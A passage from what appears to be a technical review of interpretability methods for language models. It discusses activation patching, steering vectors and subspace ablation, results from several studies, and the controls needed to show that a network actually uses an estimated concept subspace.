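In the running example, we can calculate what patching would do. Suppose the network decides the tense from the sign of βᵀh, and we patch present-tense states with past-tense donors from unrelated sentences. The table gives the share of cases that the network then reads as past tense:

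| Patched direction | Network reads with β = (1, −0.9) | Network reads with β = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 15.9% |
| Probe | 98.9% | 54.4% |
| Difference of means | 77.1% | 84.1% |
| First principal component | 35.4% | 66.0% |
| Whole state | 98.9% | 84.1% |

Patching works perfectly when the patched direction is the one the network uses to read the concept. In the first column, patching δ also copies the donor's nuisance variation into the first coordinate, where the second coordinate no longer cancels it. In both columns, patching δ would work as well as patching the whole state if the two sentences had identical nuisance variation. Well-matched prompts therefore make δ look better as a patching direction.

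In the first column, the first principal component does worse (35.4%) than its complement (64.6%). An experimenter who ran only the first patch might take 35.4% as a partial success because it is far above 1.1%.

### Patching relations in Llama and Qwen

Tang and colleagues used most of these controls on factual relations. Each prompt contained 12 examples of one of 34 relations, followed by a question. In the corrupted version, the examples had no consistent relation. The researchers patched the hidden state at the last token in layer 30 of Llama's 32 layers.

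To estimate the subspace, they calculated the covariance between the hidden states and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. An SVD then gave the smallest subspace that accounted for 98% of it, measured by squared singular values. They repeated the experiment in Qwen 2.5 7B and on a translation task, in which the examples showed whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

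| | Llama, facts | Qwen, facts | Llama, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
| No patch | 40.0 | 32.5 | near 0 |
| Consistent examples | 66.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 |
| Whole state patched | 65.5 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| Subspace patched | 60.5 | 53.0 | 29.6 |
| Complement patched | 40.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 |

When Llama answered factual questions, patching under 2% of the dimensions restored 79% of the accuracy lost to corruption, while patching the rest restored none of it.

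Swaps between two relations gave a similar result. When the donor's prompt asked for a different relation, patching the subspace made Llama give the answer for that relation in 58.8% of cases. Llama gave that answer in 2.5% of cases without a patch, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same dimension and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task.

The random subspace is a weak control. On average, a random 73-dimensional subspace contains only 1.8% of the squared length of h′ − h, so patching it changes the hidden state very little. The subspace from another task is a better control, because hidden states probably vary much more within it than within a random one. Random directions drawn with the covariance of the hidden states, or a set of leading principal components, would also be stricter controls.

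The complement has more effect than the last row suggests. On the French task, adding it to the subspace raised accuracy from 29.6% to 52.6%, although the complement alone had almost no effect. In a separate test on factual relations, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples caused in the hidden state and added only its complement part to a prompt without examples. Accuracy rose from 39% when the change came from one example to 58% when it came from 12. They conclude that the subspace is the main carrier of the relation but not the only one.

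A more serious problem is that patching may have copied the answer "Paris" instead of the relation "capital of". Layer 30 is close to the output, the researchers chose the subspace for its covariance with the answers' unembedding vectors, and the donor prompt asked about the same subject. A donor prompt about another country would separate the two explanations. Patching from a question about France into one about Italy should give "Rome" if the subspace carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

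Tang and colleagues also use different kinds of direction in their theory and experiments. They prove that, in a linear model with enough tasks, the concept subspace can be identified by multiplying the covariance between inputs and answers by the inverse covariance of the inputs, which gives reading directions. Their experiments leave out the inverse, which gives writing directions. The two subspaces are the same if variation inside the concept subspace is uncorrelated with variation outside it. Tang and colleagues assume this in the simplest case of their theory, but it is false in the running example.

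### Why good detectors can steer badly

Patching copies a component from a real hidden state, while steering adds a fixed vector to every hidden state. The second intervention can fail even with a direction that detects the concept very well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities for hundreds of concepts in *AxBench*, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection they calculated the AUROC. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The approximate averages over both models were:

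| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| PCA | 0.65 | 0.11 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but it steered less than half as well, and no better than PCA. All three methods scored low on steering, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9.

The earlier example of two equally useful directions, A and B, shows how this can happen. The class gap is 2 along A and 0.2 along B (two standard deviations in each case), and the best probe has weights of 2 and 20. A steering vector of length 2 in the probe's direction moves the hidden state by 0.2 along A, a tenth of the class gap, and by 2 along B, ten times the gap. This hardly affects the network if it reads the concept from A, but if it reads from B, the shift of 20 standard deviations could easily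 disrupt the text. A step of the same length along δ moves the state by almost exactly the class gap in both directions.

PCA does badly at both tasks, probably because its first component often doesn't vary with the concept. The mean difference also steered best in Im and Li's comparison, but the vectors had unequal lengths, which weakens this evidence.

Even the difference of means steers some concepts unreliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering was more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

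We can express the first condition with the covariance D of the differences within pairs. In a space with many dimensions, the average cosine between two pairs' differences is roughly

‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + trace of D)

A low value means that the average change, δ, poorly describes the change in any one example, even if we use enough pairs to estimate δ precisely. If the trace of D is four times ‖δ‖², the typical cosine is only 0.2. Researchers can calculate this cosine before steering, and it takes no more computation than calculating δ.

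### Arithmetic subspaces in three models

Kumar and colleagues, whose method for estimating subspaces from weighted class means was described earlier, also tested whether the subspaces affect the answers. They gave their three models problems such as 23 × 17 and intervened at the final "=" sign, using only problems that the model answered correctly. The subspaces had a median of nine dimensions.

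As one diagnostic, Kumar and colleagues compared a discriminant analysis inside the estimated subspace with one in all 4,096 dimensions. They counted a cosine of at least 0.9 between the leading directions as agreement and 0.7 to 0.9 as partial agreement, but they don't report how often the two analyses agreed. Even with perfect estimates, the two may not agree well. In the running example, the subspace of the class means is the line through δ, so a discriminant inside it must lie along δ, and the cosine between δ and the full discriminant is 0.74.

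The main intervention was ablation, which replaces the part of the hidden state inside the subspace with its average over all the problems. For the six main quantities in addition, such as the two numbers and their sum, ablation changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Middle layer | Two later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | −1.9 | −15.6 | −53.0 | −17.1 and −12.2 |
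| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −28.3 | −6.4 and −15.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.5 | −1.5 | −47.3 | −19.1 and −29.5 |

Almost all of these quantities passed the decodability test at every layer, including layer 4, where ablation had little or no effect. Decodability alone therefore doesn't show that the network uses a subspace. But the small effects in early layers don't prove that the information there is useless, because Kumar and colleagues changed only the last token, and attention in later layers could bring in the same information again from earlier tokens.

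They also compared each subspace with five random ones of the same dimension. For the main quantities in both tasks, ablating the subspace lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.85 more than ablating the random ones did. Patching in the subspace's values from a problem with a different value raised the logit of that problem's answer by 1.70 more than the same patch in the random subspaces did.

These differences are substantial, but Kumar and colleagues note that their control matches the subspace's dimension but not its variance. A random nine-dimensional subspace holds about 0.2% of the variance on average. Projecting the hidden states onto the estimated subspaces, however, left the order of the distances between problems almost unchanged, so each subspace seems either to hold most of the variation between problems or to leave out a part that is nearly constant. Removing so much variation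 might damage the answers whatever the subspace represents, so a control with equal variance is needed.

The hidden states also have structure outside the estimated subspaces. For addition, the largest eigenvalue there averaged six to eight times the level expected from pure noise, with a maximum of 27 times. This is good evidence that each subspace omits some structure, but not that the omitted structure is part of that subspace's concept. The remaining variance could come from other properties of the problem, and the noise level is calculated assuming equal variance in every direction.

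### An effect on the output doesn't identify the concept

Intervening on a subspace can change the output even if the subspace represents a different concept from the one it was labeled with. For example, a subspace estimated for the last digit of 23 × 17 may represent the partial product 3 × 7 = 21 instead, and ablating it would harm the answer whichever of the two it represents.

To test for this, Kumar and colleagues fitted curves such as circles and helices to the hidden states inside each subspace, then fitted them again after removing the subspaces of related quantities. They called a shape "owned" if the removal strengthened the evidence for it relative to a smooth curve without repetition, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 cases, 19% were owned and 81% inherited. The rule is strict, since a shape counts as inherited even if the evidence for it weakens only slightly.

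Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often. Ablating the few dimensions that the shape occupied changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5, relative to ablating the random subspaces, in 41% of owned cases and 42% of inherited ones. The last digit in multiplication was inherited in all 30 cases tested, yet ablating its shape lowered the logit by an average of 0.40 to 0.82, depending on the model. The size of an effect therefore helps little in deciding which concept a subspace represents, and interventions need the same checks for correlated variables as probes do.

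### Other subspaces and unused pathways

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the subspace is unique. Naowarat and colleagues found more than one subspace from which a probe could read gender, and later layers of a network may also be able to read it from several. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that differently worded prompts gave steering vectors with clearly different directions but similar effects. Researchers can test for a second subspace by ablating two candidates separately and then together. If each ablation alone barely changes the behaviour but the two together destroy it, either subspace is enough to support the behaviour without the other.

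Patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary text, but raising it would shift the output toward the past tense. The difference between a past-tense donor, (1, 0), and a present-tense state, (−1, 0), is (2, 0). Its projection onto the direction (1, 1) is (1, 1), so patching that direction changes the present-tense state to (0, 1). The output then shifts toward the past tense because the second coordinate has risen, even though later layers still ignore the coordinate that encodes tense.

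Neither coordinate explains how the network handles tense, because the first has no effect and the second never varies. A random subspace of the same dimension wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would barely overlap with either coordinate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own control.

Two of the other controls, patching the whole state and patching the complement, can help. In this example, patching the whole state has no effect, since the donor's second coordinate is also zero. If the network also reads tense from a third coordinate, patching the whole state works, but patching the complement of (1, 1) lowers the second coordinate to −1 and pushes the output the wrong way. Accuracy below the unpatched level after patching the complement is therefore a warning sign. Tang and colleagues found that patching the complement in Qwen reduced accuracy from 32.5% to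 21.0%. Such a drop could also occur because combining parts of two states disrupts the computation, so it doesn't prove that there is an unused pathway.

Ordinary inputs allow a further check without intervention. Some past-tense sentences score lower along the estimated direction than others. If the network uses that direction, it should tend to assign lower probability to past-tense continuations of the lower-scoring sentences, after controlling for length, topic and wording. In the example of the unused pathway, the scores wouldn't predict these probabilities.
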